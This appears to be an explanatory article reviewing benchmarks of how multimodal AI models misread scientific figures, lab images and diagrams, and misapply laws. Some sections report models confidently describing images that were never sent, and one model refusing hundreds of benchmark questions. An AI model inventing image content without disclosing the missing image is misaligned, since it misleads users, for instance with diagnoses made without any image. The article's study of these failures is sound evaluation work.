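If a model reads the second point as −15.25 instead of −15.75, Q falls to 160 kJ/mol and D₀ comes out about 20 times too small. Between the two points, D is wrong by a factor of 3.2 at most, but an engineer who uses the results to predict diffusion at 600 K gets a D that is 28 times too high. The depth that atoms reach in a given time grows with the square root of D, so the engineer would expect them to go more than five times as deep as they do. A user is unlikely to notice the error, because 160 kJ/mol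 is an ordinary activation energy for diffusion in a metal.

A model that read the points correctly but took the logarithm as natural instead of base 10 would get Q = 83 kJ/mol. Users can catch this error more easily because the axis title states the base.

GPT-4o solved this problem in 3 of 10 attempts, and o1 and GPT-5 each solved it in 5 of 8.

A phase diagram, which shows whether a mixture is solid, liquid or both at each temperature and composition, can magnify a misreading too. Another problem in the set uses an alloy containing 30% of metal B by weight, at a temperature where half of it has melted. The task is to find the composition of the solid and of the liquid, which lie on two boundary lines. The experts accepted 15–17% of B for the solid and 41–44% for the liquid. The melted fraction follows from the lever rule:

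liquid fraction = (C − Cₛ)/(Cₗ − Cₛ)

where C is the share of B in the whole alloy, and Cₛ and Cₗ are its shares in the solid and the liquid. With 16% and 44%, the result is 14/28 = 50%, as the problem states.

For an alloy with 18% B at the same temperature, the formula gives 2/28 = 7% liquid. Reading the solid boundary as 17% instead of 16% gives 1/27 = 4%, and reading it as 15% gives 3/29 = 10%. All three readings are within the experts' range. Small reading errors change the answer this much because the alloy's composition is so close to the boundary. A model that stated "4% liquid" without a margin of error would be overconfident even if it had read the diagram as well as an expert.

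### Which readings fail

On the full MaterialFigBench set, with one attempt per problem in ChatGPT, GPT-4o got 33% right, o1 got 44% and GPT-5 in thinking mode got 55%. Yoshitake and colleagues found that these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, understood the questions and generally followed the right steps, and that most wrong answers came from misreading the images.

The models read printed numbers well. Yoshitake and colleagues gave them two versions of the iron–carbon phase diagram, one printed with the values 0.76 and 0.022 and the other with 0.77 and 0.0218, and their answers matched whichever version they received. The models did much worse on problems that required a direction, a distance or a position. All of them did poorly on crystal directions and on stress–strain curves, which show how a material stretches under load. On the copper–silver phase diagram, a standard textbook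 example, newer models were better at naming phases, but every model failed the problem that required measuring distances on the diagram.

Some problems combine several readings. In one, the model has to read a metal's strength from one graph, pick the relevant plot from the others, and use the strength to find the size of the metal's crystal grains. Accuracy on this problem stayed low in every generation of models.

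Rounding explains some of the failures. One problem asks for the maximum load a 12.8 mm thick metal rod can bear. The stress–strain curve peaks at 450 N/mm² and the rod's cross-section is 128.7 mm², so the load is 57,915 N. GPT-4o usually gave that figure and earned credit. The newer o1 and GPT-5 answered 58 kN and got no credit, because Yoshitake and colleagues required three significant digits. The two answers differ by 0.15%, far less than the uncertainty in reading 450 off a graph. Excessive rounding also accounts for three of the 37 problems that no model solved.

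The accepted ranges can also be too wide. One problem asks for the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal, which is calculated from the angle of a peak in an X-ray pattern. The experts accepted any reading from 43° to 47°, which allows any spacing from 0.1934 to 0.2104 nm. With the X-rays used in the problem, iron, nickel and copper all have their strongest peak in that range, at about 44.7°, 44.5° and 43.3°, so a model could earn full credit with a reading too coarse to tell the three metals apart.

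The models' memory raised some scores. The set hides carbon's name in the iron–carbon diagrams by calling it "X", but the models often recognised it and used the values they had learned. They still solved such problems when Yoshitake and colleagues erased the values from the figure or left the figure out. The researchers also suspect that memory affected a silicon problem, which every model failed although all of them solved the matching germanium problem from the same image. That evidence is weaker, because the two materials have separate curves on a logarithmic axis and one may be harder to read. *MatPhaseBench* (2026) should make recall less useful, because its 200 phase diagrams cover 189 material systems and come from journal articles published between 1980 and 2003.

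Asking again would not have exposed many of the errors. Yoshitake and colleagues gave GPT-5 each of 137 problems eight times through OpenAI's programming interface. It got 51 right every time and 31 wrong every time. On the other 55, including the Arrhenius problem, which it got right five times out of eight, a user who asked several times would get different answers. On the 31 it always got wrong, asking again would not have produced the correct answer, but the wrong answers may have varied, which would still be a warning.

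### Figures with many panels

In a Western blot, the darkness of a band shows how much of a protein a sample contains. Readers compare each band with a second band, the loading control, which shows how much material went into that lane. Suppose the protein band in a treated sample is half as dark as in the untreated one. If the loading control is also half as dark, the treatment did not change the protein's level, and a model that compared only the protein bands would wrongly report a 50% drop.

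Earlier test sets used simpler images. According to Yoshitake and colleagues, MaCBench pairs laboratory photographs, crystal structures and atomic force microscope images with multiple-choice questions. MicroVQA has about 1,000 questions on microscope images that average 1.9 panels each, and Scientists' First Exam has about 800 questions, with 2.3 panels per image. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) introduced 2,457 questions about practical research skills in biology, including reading figures, and *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding successor.

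Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Scientific Experimental Images*, built a question set called SPUR from 1,084 figures in open-access biomedical papers, with an average of 14.3 panels per figure. They had GPT-4o draft the questions and then answer each one ten times without the image. They discarded any question it got right at least five times, and specialists reviewed the rest, leaving 4,264 multiple-choice questions.

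The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 20 models. It leaves out one small category, questions that combine different types of panel.

| What the question asks for | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.1 | GLM-4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts and values | 61.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 57.7 |
| Shapes of cells and tissues | 67.7 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
| Which panel shows which condition | 59.7 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 57.7 |
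| Trends across similar panels | 51.0 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Direction of an effect | 90.3 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 80.9 |
| Size of an effect | 58.9 | 60.0 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| All questions | 60.6 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 59.9 |

The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score above 60% overall. Ding and colleagues conclude that all the models fall far short of experts, but their results table has no human score.

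The models were much better at judging whether a treatment raised or lowered something than at judging by how much. Gemini 3 Pro got 90% of the first kind of question right and 59% of the second. Direction is easier to see, since a reader only has to notice that one set of bands is darker than another. It is also easier to guess, because published experiments often come out the way their design suggests. GPT-4o couldn't guess an answer from the wording, but a newer model might. So "the drug reduces the protein" deserves more trust than "the drug reduces the protein by 60%".

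Even Gemini 3 Pro failed two times in five to match panels to the right conditions, an error similar to attaching a label to the wrong object. Trend questions were harder when they involved more relations between panels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 60.7% correctly with one relation and 34.0% with four. On questions about shapes, Ministral 3 14B scored 70.5% for structures inside cells but 42.8% for microorganisms, so a model's accuracy on one type of micrograph is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

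Asking a model to reason at greater length didn't reliably help. Ding and colleagues tried four methods for making models write out or plan their reasoning, and GLM-4.5V scored lower with all four. They also split 423 questions by whether Qwen3-VL-30B had read the image correctly. With Visualization-of-Thought, a prompting method in which the model writes out a mental picture at each step, the share of correct answers rose from 72% to 99% when the model had read the image correctly and fell from 32% to 9% when it hadn't. Its score on the whole set rose by only 1.5 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A detailed explanation of a misread figure is therefore no sign that the answer is right, and it may make the error more convincing.

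### Raw images from the laboratory

All the figures so far come from textbooks, published papers or exams. A researcher in a laboratory is more likely to photograph a gel just after running it and ask a model what happened.

A gel sorts pieces of DNA by length, with shorter pieces moving farther. One lane contains a ladder, a mixture of pieces of known lengths. Over much of the gel, the distance a piece travels depends roughly on the logarithm of its length, so the gel works like a logarithmic axis with the ladder bands as its only tick marks. If the bands for 1,000 and 500 base pairs are 60 pixels apart, a band halfway between them is about 707 base pairs long, not 750. Misplacing the band by 10 pixels changes the result by about 12%. Mistaking one ladder band for its neighbour is much worse because it shifts every length read from the gel. If the ladder has bands at 500, 1,000 and 1,500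 base pairs, a piece of 1,000 could be misread as 1,500.

OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a benchmark for this sort of work, on 6 November 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. DeepTech深科技 reports that OpenAI drew them from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company, and that they include gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. The model has to read the data, spot mistakes and judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a conclusion.

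With a setting that allows extra reasoning on each task, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. GPT-6 Astra may have completed fewer than two-thirds of the tasks, because it could have earned partial credit on many that it didn't complete. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't make the model's judgement reliable in a laboratory, and says the model needs to improve at reading images, checking controls and using experimental context.

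GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong colony when it read a gel from colony PCR, a quick test for finding bacteria that have taken up a piece of DNA. In this test, a researcher takes a few cells from each colony, copies one stretch of their DNA and runs the copies on a gel. If that stretch is 500 base pairs long and the inserted gene adds 1,000, colonies with the gene show a band at 1,500 and the others show one at 500. The model correctly told two patterns of bands apart but matched them to the wrong samples.

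The published description doesn't show whether the model confused the order of the lanes, a perception error, or expected the wrong pattern from the colony it was looking for, a knowledge error. A control lane with DNA known to contain the gene would show which pattern to look for, provided the model used it. The user would have trouble noticing the mistake from the answer alone, because a correct reading would also describe two clear patterns.

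In another task, the model counted the colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, ending about 12% above the reference count. These errors partly cancelled out, so the 12% difference understates how many the model made. On a plate with 100 colonies, for example, missing 8 and counting 20 empty spots would give 112.

How much a 12% error matters depends on what the count is for. Researchers often use colony counts to estimate how many living cells a culture contained. They dilute the culture, spread a little on a plate and multiply the count by the dilution factor. A count of about 100 varies by chance by about 10 from plate to plate, so on one plate the model's error is about the same size as the chance variation. Averaging three plates reduces the chance variation to about 6%, but it doesn't reduce the model's error if the model overcounts every plate.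 If the task is to pick out individual colonies for further work, a correct total doesn't help when the model has marked spots that contain no colony.

The counting error is easier to catch than the gel error because the model marked the colonies it counted. In an image from OpenAI, two clearly visible colonies have no mark, so anyone comparing the marks with the plate could see the error.

OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory data. Before publication, researchers pick the experiment that worked, crop the image, adjust its contrast, and label the lanes and the ladder. The published figure usually has one clear message. A raw photograph may have smeared lanes, uneven lighting, a band too bright to measure, and no record of which sample went where. Sometimes the right answer is that the gel failed and should be rerun,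 but papers seldom include such gels. Models have also had far more chance to learn from published figures, which appear online with explanatory captions.

This explanation is plausible, but a fair test would need to show models the same experiment as both a raw image and a published figure. Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable because the questions, scoring and models all differ. The results on SPUR also show that published figures are already hard for models. The closest evidence concerns attached material in general. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-Rosalind model passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of those that came with files or links.

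## Answers that do not come from the image

The errors described so far start with a misreading of the image. A model can also answer without using the image, and if the answer is right, it still counts as correct in an accuracy score. Or the model can describe the image correctly and then give an answer that doesn't follow from the description.

A biology question might show a drawing of the heart and ask which chamber receives deoxygenated blood from the body. Anyone who remembers school biology can answer "the right atrium" without looking at the drawing. A model's language prior is the answer it would give based on the wording of the question alone. Researchers measure its effect with a text-only control, which repeats the question without the image, as Jiang and colleagues did on VisScience.

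### One question in five forms

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, collected 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from Indian textbooks and exam papers for grades 9 to 12. Annotators discarded the questions they thought a person could solve without the image. The researchers then put each remaining question to 18 models in five forms:

- the image and the question text, which is the usual form
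- the question text alone
- one picture with the question printed in it, so that the model also has to read the question
- the image and the text, plus an expert's notes on what the image shows
- a two-step form, in which the model first describes the image and then answers from its own description, without the image

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and for GPT-5. Both date from 2025.

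| Form | Qwen, chemistry | GPT-5, chemistry | Qwen, biology | GPT-5, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 49.5 | 71.2 | 57.8 | 78.3 |
| Text alone | 18.4 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 51.2 |
| Question printed in the image | 40.7 | 62.4 | 50.6 | 71.1 |
| Image, text and expert notes | 63.1 | 79.1 | 68.4 | 84.2 |
| Model's own description | 57.2 | 72.0 | 63.7 | 78.9 |

Kukreja and colleagues calculate several measures from these scores. The two that matter most here are

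language prior gap = accuracy from text alone ÷ accuracy with image and text

integration gap = accuracy from the model's own description − accuracy with image and text

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B in chemistry, the language prior gap is 18.4 ÷ 49.5 = 0.37 and the integration gap is 57.2 − 49.5 = +7.7 points. In biology, the gaps are 0.69 and +5.9 points.

The language prior gap averaged 0.37 in chemistry and 0.68 in biology across all models. The integration gap was positive for every open model, averaging +7.8 points in chemistry and +5.7 in biology. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, it was never more than +0.8. These averages are approximate, because the results table lists 17 models instead of 18, and the 14 open models in it average +8.1 in chemistry and +6.0 in biology.

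For the open models, the integration gap was larger for molecular structures (+9.4) than for anatomical drawings (+4.2), and larger for questions that take several steps (+9.8) than for those that only require identifying something (+5.1). Kukreja and colleagues conclude that open models extract the right information from an image but lose it when they reason directly from the image. They suspect the problem lies in the projector, which converts visual tokens for the language part, and in how the language part uses those tokens.

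### What text-only scores prove

The language prior gap is a ratio of two totals, and a model may solve different questions without the image than with it. A gap of 0.68 in biology therefore doesn't mean that 68% of the model's correct answers came from the wording.

Lucky guesses also raise the ratio. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, and the text-only prompt required the models to commit to a single answer. GPT-5's 24.3% in chemistry is close to that, although the set also contains questions with numerical answers, which guessing almost never gets right.

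The ratio can also fall while models get better at answering from the wording, if their scores with the image rise proportionally more. In chemistry, the smallest InternVL3 model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 15.3% from text alone and 33.6% with the image, a ratio of 0.46. The largest, with 78 billion, scored 21.1% and 62.4%, a ratio of 0.34.

The high figure for biology probably reflects the questions as much as the models. The heart question above is one of the paper's examples. Another shows a diagram of the female reproductive system with parts marked A, B and C, and asks which hormone causes ovulation, what happens to part B if there is no fertilisation, and what the corpus luteum does. Only the part about B needs the diagram. The annotators were supposed to have removed questions that don't need their images, but GPT-5 still answered half the biology questions without the images.

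Answering such a question from memory isn't an error, and the student who asked gets the right answer. But it is a mistake to take GPT-5's biology score of 78% as evidence that it can read biological diagrams.

Chemistry questions such as "What is the IUPAC name of this compound?" contain far fewer clues to their answers. *MMClima* (2026), a test set on climate science, suggests that careful question-writing can also make questions harder to answer without the image. It reports that annotators first marked the visual trends in each figure to discourage questions that the caption could answer. GPT-5 got 85.3% of yes/no questions right with the figure and 2.9% with only the caption. Since random guessing would get about 50%, GPT-5 must usually have declined to answer or given a reply that the scoring didn't accept. A low text-only score can therefore mean that the model had no useful information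 or that it declined to guess.

### Why a description can beat the image

The first step in measuring the integration gap has a weakness. The model has the question while it describes the image, and although the prompt forbids it to answer, a good description of the relevant part may already contain the answer. In one of Kukreja and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the functional group circled in a structure, and the sample description states that the circle highlights the –OH group, which leaves little to work out in the second step.

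The expert notes have a similar problem because they supply knowledge as well as a clean reading of the image. For the reproductive system diagram, they mention that a surge of LH triggers ovulation, which answers the question about the hormone. GPT-5's gain of 7.9 points from the notes in chemistry may therefore overstate how much it misread the images.

The two-step form also lets the model write more. When given the image and text, it could reply only with an option letter, a number or a sentence, but its description could be any length. Kukreja and colleagues tested the effect of this by letting the models reason at length with the image. In chemistry, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 49.5% to 51.3% when told to think step by step, and to 53.1% in its thinking mode, which closes 3.6 points of the 7.7-point gap. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the thinking mode closes 3.5 of 5.6 points. The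 researchers attribute a quarter or less of the gap to longer reasoning, but these scores work out to 47% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored exactly 2.6 points higher when they reasoned from the image than when they answered from their own descriptions of it. All three also had an integration gap of exactly +0.8 in chemistry. Even with 7,000 questions, chance would normally make such differences vary by a few tenths of a point between models, so the neat contrast between open and closed models needs independent replication.

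Another control supports the integration gap better. The researchers gave each model the image along with its own description of it. If the gain came from answers hidden in the descriptions, it should have survived. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 50.5%, compared with 57.2% from the description alone, and every open model in this control lost most of its gain. Having the image present somehow made these models worse at using their own descriptions.

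Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, had two Qwen models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B describe images from 17 benchmarks without seeing the questions, unlike in DISSECT. On average, the models scored between 0.1 and 3.4 points lower when they answered from their own descriptions than from the images, so the advantage that DISSECT found disappeared. This suggests that much of the gain in DISSECT came from knowing what to look for. It doesn't rule out an integration problem, because a description written without the question can leave out a detail needed to answer it, and the models and benchmarks were different.

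There is little sign that stronger models do better with descriptions than with images. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested 12 model set-ups on 12 question parts from the international physics, chemistry and biology olympiads, four times each. The models averaged 72.8% with the images. Replacing the images with checked descriptions lowered the average by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance, but in chemistry the drop was 5.0 points. Removing the visual information altogether lowered the average by 22.9 points, so the models still earned about half the marks.

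*OmniPhys* (2026), a test set built from Chinese physics teaching material, reports that models did best with the image on average, but that some did better with the question text alone.

Some failures that look like poor use of an image may be failures to combine facts, whatever form the facts come in. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of eight cards, each listing details such as cost, weight and colour, and which other cards it could go with. The model had to pick three cards that could go together, met a colour rule and stayed within a budget.

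Gemma 3 27B read every card correctly when it saw the cards one at a time, but picked a valid set in 19.8% of cases. When the researchers supplied the same facts as text, it picked one in 33.5%, so the image accounts for only some of the difficulty. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every separate question about the full grid correctly in 362 cases, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of them.

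Models must combine information in the same way to read a scientific figure with several panels. In the Western blot example, a model might describe both the protein bands and the loading controls correctly and still wrongly conclude that the protein level fell. Someone checking its description of the blot would find no mistake.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

When an image fails to upload, a model should say that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do this. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine, biology and technical drawings, and sent them without the images. Every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those used in benchmarks,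 the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

For each of five kinds of medical image, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without supplying the image. "Normal" was among the most common invented answers, but diseases together far outnumbered it and included heart attacks and melanoma. If a skin photograph fails to upload, the user may get a cancer diagnosis even though the model never received the image.

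Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models of that time on six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they compared than when they left the image out without saying so. DISSECT's text-only prompt also states that no image is available, so its results may understate how much models can get from the wording when they act as though an image were there.

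The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and beat the radiologists by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written, which would not help a patient.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, the microscopy benchmark, this removed 802 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

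That fall exaggerates the problem. MicroVQA questions can have five options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 20% right. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and the method would delete all of those even if the wording gave nothing away. The remaining questions are the ones where every model expected the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on them, which is below random guessing, so that score is a poor estimate of how well it reads micrographs in general.

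The evidence from inside the models is more tentative. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest that models invent image content in two ways: they answer from the wording alone, or they form a false internal image and answer as if it were real. If so, better-written questions could prevent only the first kind. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models and could often tell which answers would have been much the same without the image, most reliably for radiology questions whose wording reveals little.

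However, an answer can be the same with and without the image for a good reason. A model that examines a healthy chest X-ray and a model that just expects a healthy one will both answer "no" when asked about pneumonia. Ben-Levi and colleagues present this distinction as a hypothesis and leave testing cause and effect to later work.

### Laboratory questions with the pictures removed

The most recent large text-only control covers models from late 2026. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had working researchers write 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science from papers and their own experiments. The images include gels, spectra, X-ray patterns and micrographs. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the 28 models on this benchmark (SEE), with 54.9%.

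The reviewers removed or revised questions that were answerable from the text alone. Even so, when Han and colleagues took the images away, the models together kept 59% of their correct answers, and the average score fell by 14.5 points. A model pointed out that the image was missing and declined to answer in only 9.2% of cases.

| Model | With images | Without images | Declined because the image was missing |
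|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 25.3% | 21.5% | 1.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon's higher score without images doesn't necessarily mean that it relies more on the wording than GPT-6 Astra does, because it also attempted more questions. It declined 9 questions and got about 350 of the other 1,107 right (32%), while GPT-6 Astra declined 536 and got 222 of the other 580 right (38%). GPT-6 Astra probably attempted the easier ones, so the two models may be about equally good at answering without the image, but they differ in how often they decline. A researcher who forgets to attach a gel will find out from GPT-6 Astra about half the time and from Gemini 4 Argon almost never.

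The prompt partly explains this, because it asked the models to read the question and images carefully and give the correct answer. Han and colleagues caution that a model that answers without the images hasn't necessarily invented anything, because the text still contains clues. For some models, the questions also differed slightly between the runs with and without images, for instance in how they stated numerical tolerances.

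MiMo V2.6 Pro lost fewer than 4 points without the images, so its score of 25.3% is very little evidence that it can read laboratory images. GPT-6 Astra's score provides a good deal of evidence that it can. The Claude models' scores on SEE are hard to interpret because refusals counted as errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the questions.

### When the specimen departs from the textbook

About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at their lower ends. A model that always answers "two" when asked how many separate kidneys a scan shows would score about 99.8% on a benchmark of scans from randomly chosen people, but it would be wrong for every patient with a horseshoe kidney. An image is most useful when it contradicts what the viewer expected, and a model that answers from expectation fails in those cases.

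Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, found early signs that models' answers about diagrams do not always come from the image. They drew arrows between items and asked which pairs were connected. Nine models averaged 58.9% when the arrows linked items at random and 70.9% when they linked items that belong together, although the arrows were equally easy to see in both cases.

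They also altered a food web, a diagram whose arrows show which animal eats which, and asked GPT-4o to name a predator and count the food chains. When they erased all the arrows, it gave the same answers. They then drew random arrows, which changed the correct answers, but GPT-4o repeated its old ones. Relying on general knowledge is reasonable when the arrows are missing, but not when the arrows contradict it. The test used a single diagram and a model from 2024.

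Newer models make a similar mistake with charts. In one case, *Chartographer* (2026) changed a chart so that a question about it had a new correct answer, but kept the overall shape similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly for the original chart but repeated that answer for the altered one, and its explanation relied on facts that fitted the original better. The new bands were easy to confuse with the old ones, so part of the error may be ordinary misreading.

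Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic test in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*. They matched 100 medical images of unusual anatomy with 100 of ordinary anatomy and asked 25 models the same simple questions about both. The models' average accuracy fell from 71% on the ordinary images to 28% on the unusual ones. GPT-5, the best model on the unusual images, fell from 79.9% to 43.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on the ordinary images, 89.9%, but got only 25.0% on the unusual ones. Three medical students averaged 91.2% on the ordinary images and 83.0% on the unusual ones, so the unusual images were a little harder, but not by nearly enough to explain the models' results.

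The wrong answers were mostly ones that would have been right for ordinary anatomy. Models answered "five" 74% of the time when shown a hand with extra fingers, and "two" 96% of the time when shown a fused kidney. GPT-5 got 56.1% of the unusual images wrong. In about seven in eight of those errors (49.1% of the images), it gave the answer for ordinary anatomy.

When a model's error matches the textbook, the model may still have used the image and miscounted six fingers as five. But simple miscounting should produce "seven" about as often. Mayer and colleagues also found that reversing the language prior reversed the gap between ordinary and unusual images, which points to expectation as the cause.

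Users would find these errors hard to catch. "Two kidneys" sounds right, and asking again is unlikely to help, because the results stayed stable when the researchers repeated the test. When the models could answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images. Longer reasoning changed accuracy on those images by at most 4 points. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for most models and lowered it for one.

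These models are from 2025, but the weakness persists in newer ones. Han and colleagues sorted the errors on SEE by their main cause. The most common was imprecise reading of the image, with a median share of 33.4% across the 28 models. The second, at 21.5%, was what they call prior knowledge override, where a model replaces what the image shows with a familiar pattern. It caused about 22% of the errors made by GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, or roughly 115 of the 1,116 questions for each model. Three of the four models specially trained in science had the highest shares of this error, at around 40%, though they also differ from the others in size and in how they were built.

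The sorting is approximate. Two language models assigned the causes from the text of the answers, and experts then reviewed all 19,595 of them. It can be hard to tell from the text alone whether a model misread an unusual structure or never examined it closely.

Han and colleagues saw this pattern especially in molecular structures, where models matched a drawing to a common name instead of working through its parts. Oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil, is a chain of 18 carbon atoms with one double bond in the middle. The chain bends at that bond because its two halves lie on the same side. In elaidic acid they lie on opposite sides, so the chain is nearly straight. If a model recognises an 18-carbon acid with a double bond in the middle and answers "oleic acid" for a drawing of elaidic acid, it will predict a liquid at room temperature, because oleic acid melts at about 13 °C. Elaidic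 acid melts at about 45 °C, so it is a solid.

Access to outside knowledge doesn't reliably fix this, and it can turn right answers into wrong ones. Han and colleagues gave eleven models web search and gave ten of them a tool for running code on the images as well. All eleven scored higher, but GPT-6 Astra gained only one question overall, because it corrected 53 wrong answers and spoiled 52 right ones. Across the eleven models, the researchers traced 247 spoiled answers to specific mistakes in using the tools. In 118 of these, the model mishandled the evidence, for example by relying on what it found on the web over the experiment it was shown.

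## Wrong formula, wrong law, wrong explanation

A model that has read a figure correctly still has to choose a law that fits it. Most laws hold only under certain conditions, and the figure often shows whether those conditions are met. Force times distance gives the work done only if the force is constant, and the sloping line in the block problem showed that it was not. Models usually know the relevant law. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), which sorted errors in mathematics problems, found that the most frequent specific mistake was applying an inappropriate theorem, while models rarely lacked knowledge of mathematical concepts.

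### Laws that hold only under conditions

Pythagoras' theorem is a special case of a rule for all triangles:

c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C

The last term of the law of cosines, −2ab cos C, is zero only when the angle C between sides a and b is 90°. If the sides are 6 cm and 8 cm and the figure labels the angle 80°, the third side is 9.1 cm. A model that uses Pythagoras gets 10 cm, which is about 10% too long but looks just as reasonable.

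Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, tested small open models on this condition. They asked whether the theorem applies to a triangle and varied the angle. The models often leaned towards yes when the angle wasn't 90°, and the words "right angle" in the question strongly influenced them. The researchers then trained models on theorems rewritten to spell out when each one applies, with counterexamples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 20 points on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with figures. The training also taught which part of a figure plays which role in a theorem, so attention to conditions may not account for the whole gain.

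In a physics problem from *SeePhys Pro*, a 1 kg block lies on a 3 kg board, and a force of 136 N sets the board moving. The friction coefficient is 0.4 both between block and board and between board and ground. The model treated the two as a single 4 kg object, subtracted 16 N of ground friction and got an acceleration of (136 − 16)/4 = 30 m/s². But friction can accelerate the block at no more than 0.4 × 10 = 4 m/s², so the board slides out from under it. The model also misread a distance in the figure, and Xiang and colleagues classed the whole failure as a misreading, even though the text gave all the numbers needed to rule out the block and board moving together.

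In chemistry, the condition may be shown only by a few letters above the arrow in a reaction scheme. When hydrogen bromide adds to propene, the bromine normally ends up on the middle carbon atom. If "ROOR" is written above the arrow, a peroxide is present and the bromine ends up on an end carbon instead. A model gives the same wrong product whether it overlooks the letters, which is a perception error, or reads them but applies the usual rule, which is a knowledge error.

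Conditions can also come from laws that the figure doesn't show. A Feynman diagram shows particles as lines that meet at points, and electric charge has to balance at each point. If an electron arrives and a neutrino leaves, the third line must carry away the electron's negative charge, so it can't be a photon, which has no charge. *FeynmanBench* (2026) reports that models failed to apply conservation laws like this one when identifying the inner lines of a diagram.

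*Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) warns of the same habit in research, where a model may apply the ideal gas law without checking that it holds. Under that law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. But where the pressure–volume curve is flat, the gas is condensing, and compressing it further doesn't raise the pressure.

### The healthy sister of an affected child

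A pedigree is a family tree that shows who has an inherited disease. Squares are males, circles are females, and filled symbols are people with the disease. Suppose the disease is recessive, so only people with two faulty copies of a gene (aa) have it, and people with one (Aa) are healthy carriers. Two carriers have an affected son and a healthy daughter. How likely is the daughter to be a carrier?

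Each child of two carriers has a 1/4 chance of being AA, a 1/2 chance of being Aa and a 1/4 chance of being aa. The answer 1/2 is tempting, but the daughter's symbol is empty, which rules out aa. Of the remaining 3/4, carriers make up 1/2, so

P(carrier | healthy) = (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3

A model that answers 1/2 may have read every symbol correctly. It has used the probability for a child about whom nothing is known.

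If the disease is cystic fibrosis and the daughter's partner comes from a population where 1 person in 25 is a carrier, the risk for their first child is 2/3 × 1/25 × 1/4, or 1 in 150. Using 1/2 instead of 2/3 gives 1 in 200. Both answers sound plausible to a couple who don't know the rule.

The value 2/3 has conditions of its own. If the daughter already has three healthy children with a man known to be a carrier, that is evidence against her being one. Each healthy child has a probability of 3/4 if she is a carrier and 1 if she isn't, so her probability falls to

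(2/3 × 27/64) ÷ (2/3 × 27/64 + 1/3) = 46%

The person's age also matters. If a disease never appears before age 20, a ten-year-old's empty symbol rules out nothing, so 1/2 is the right answer.

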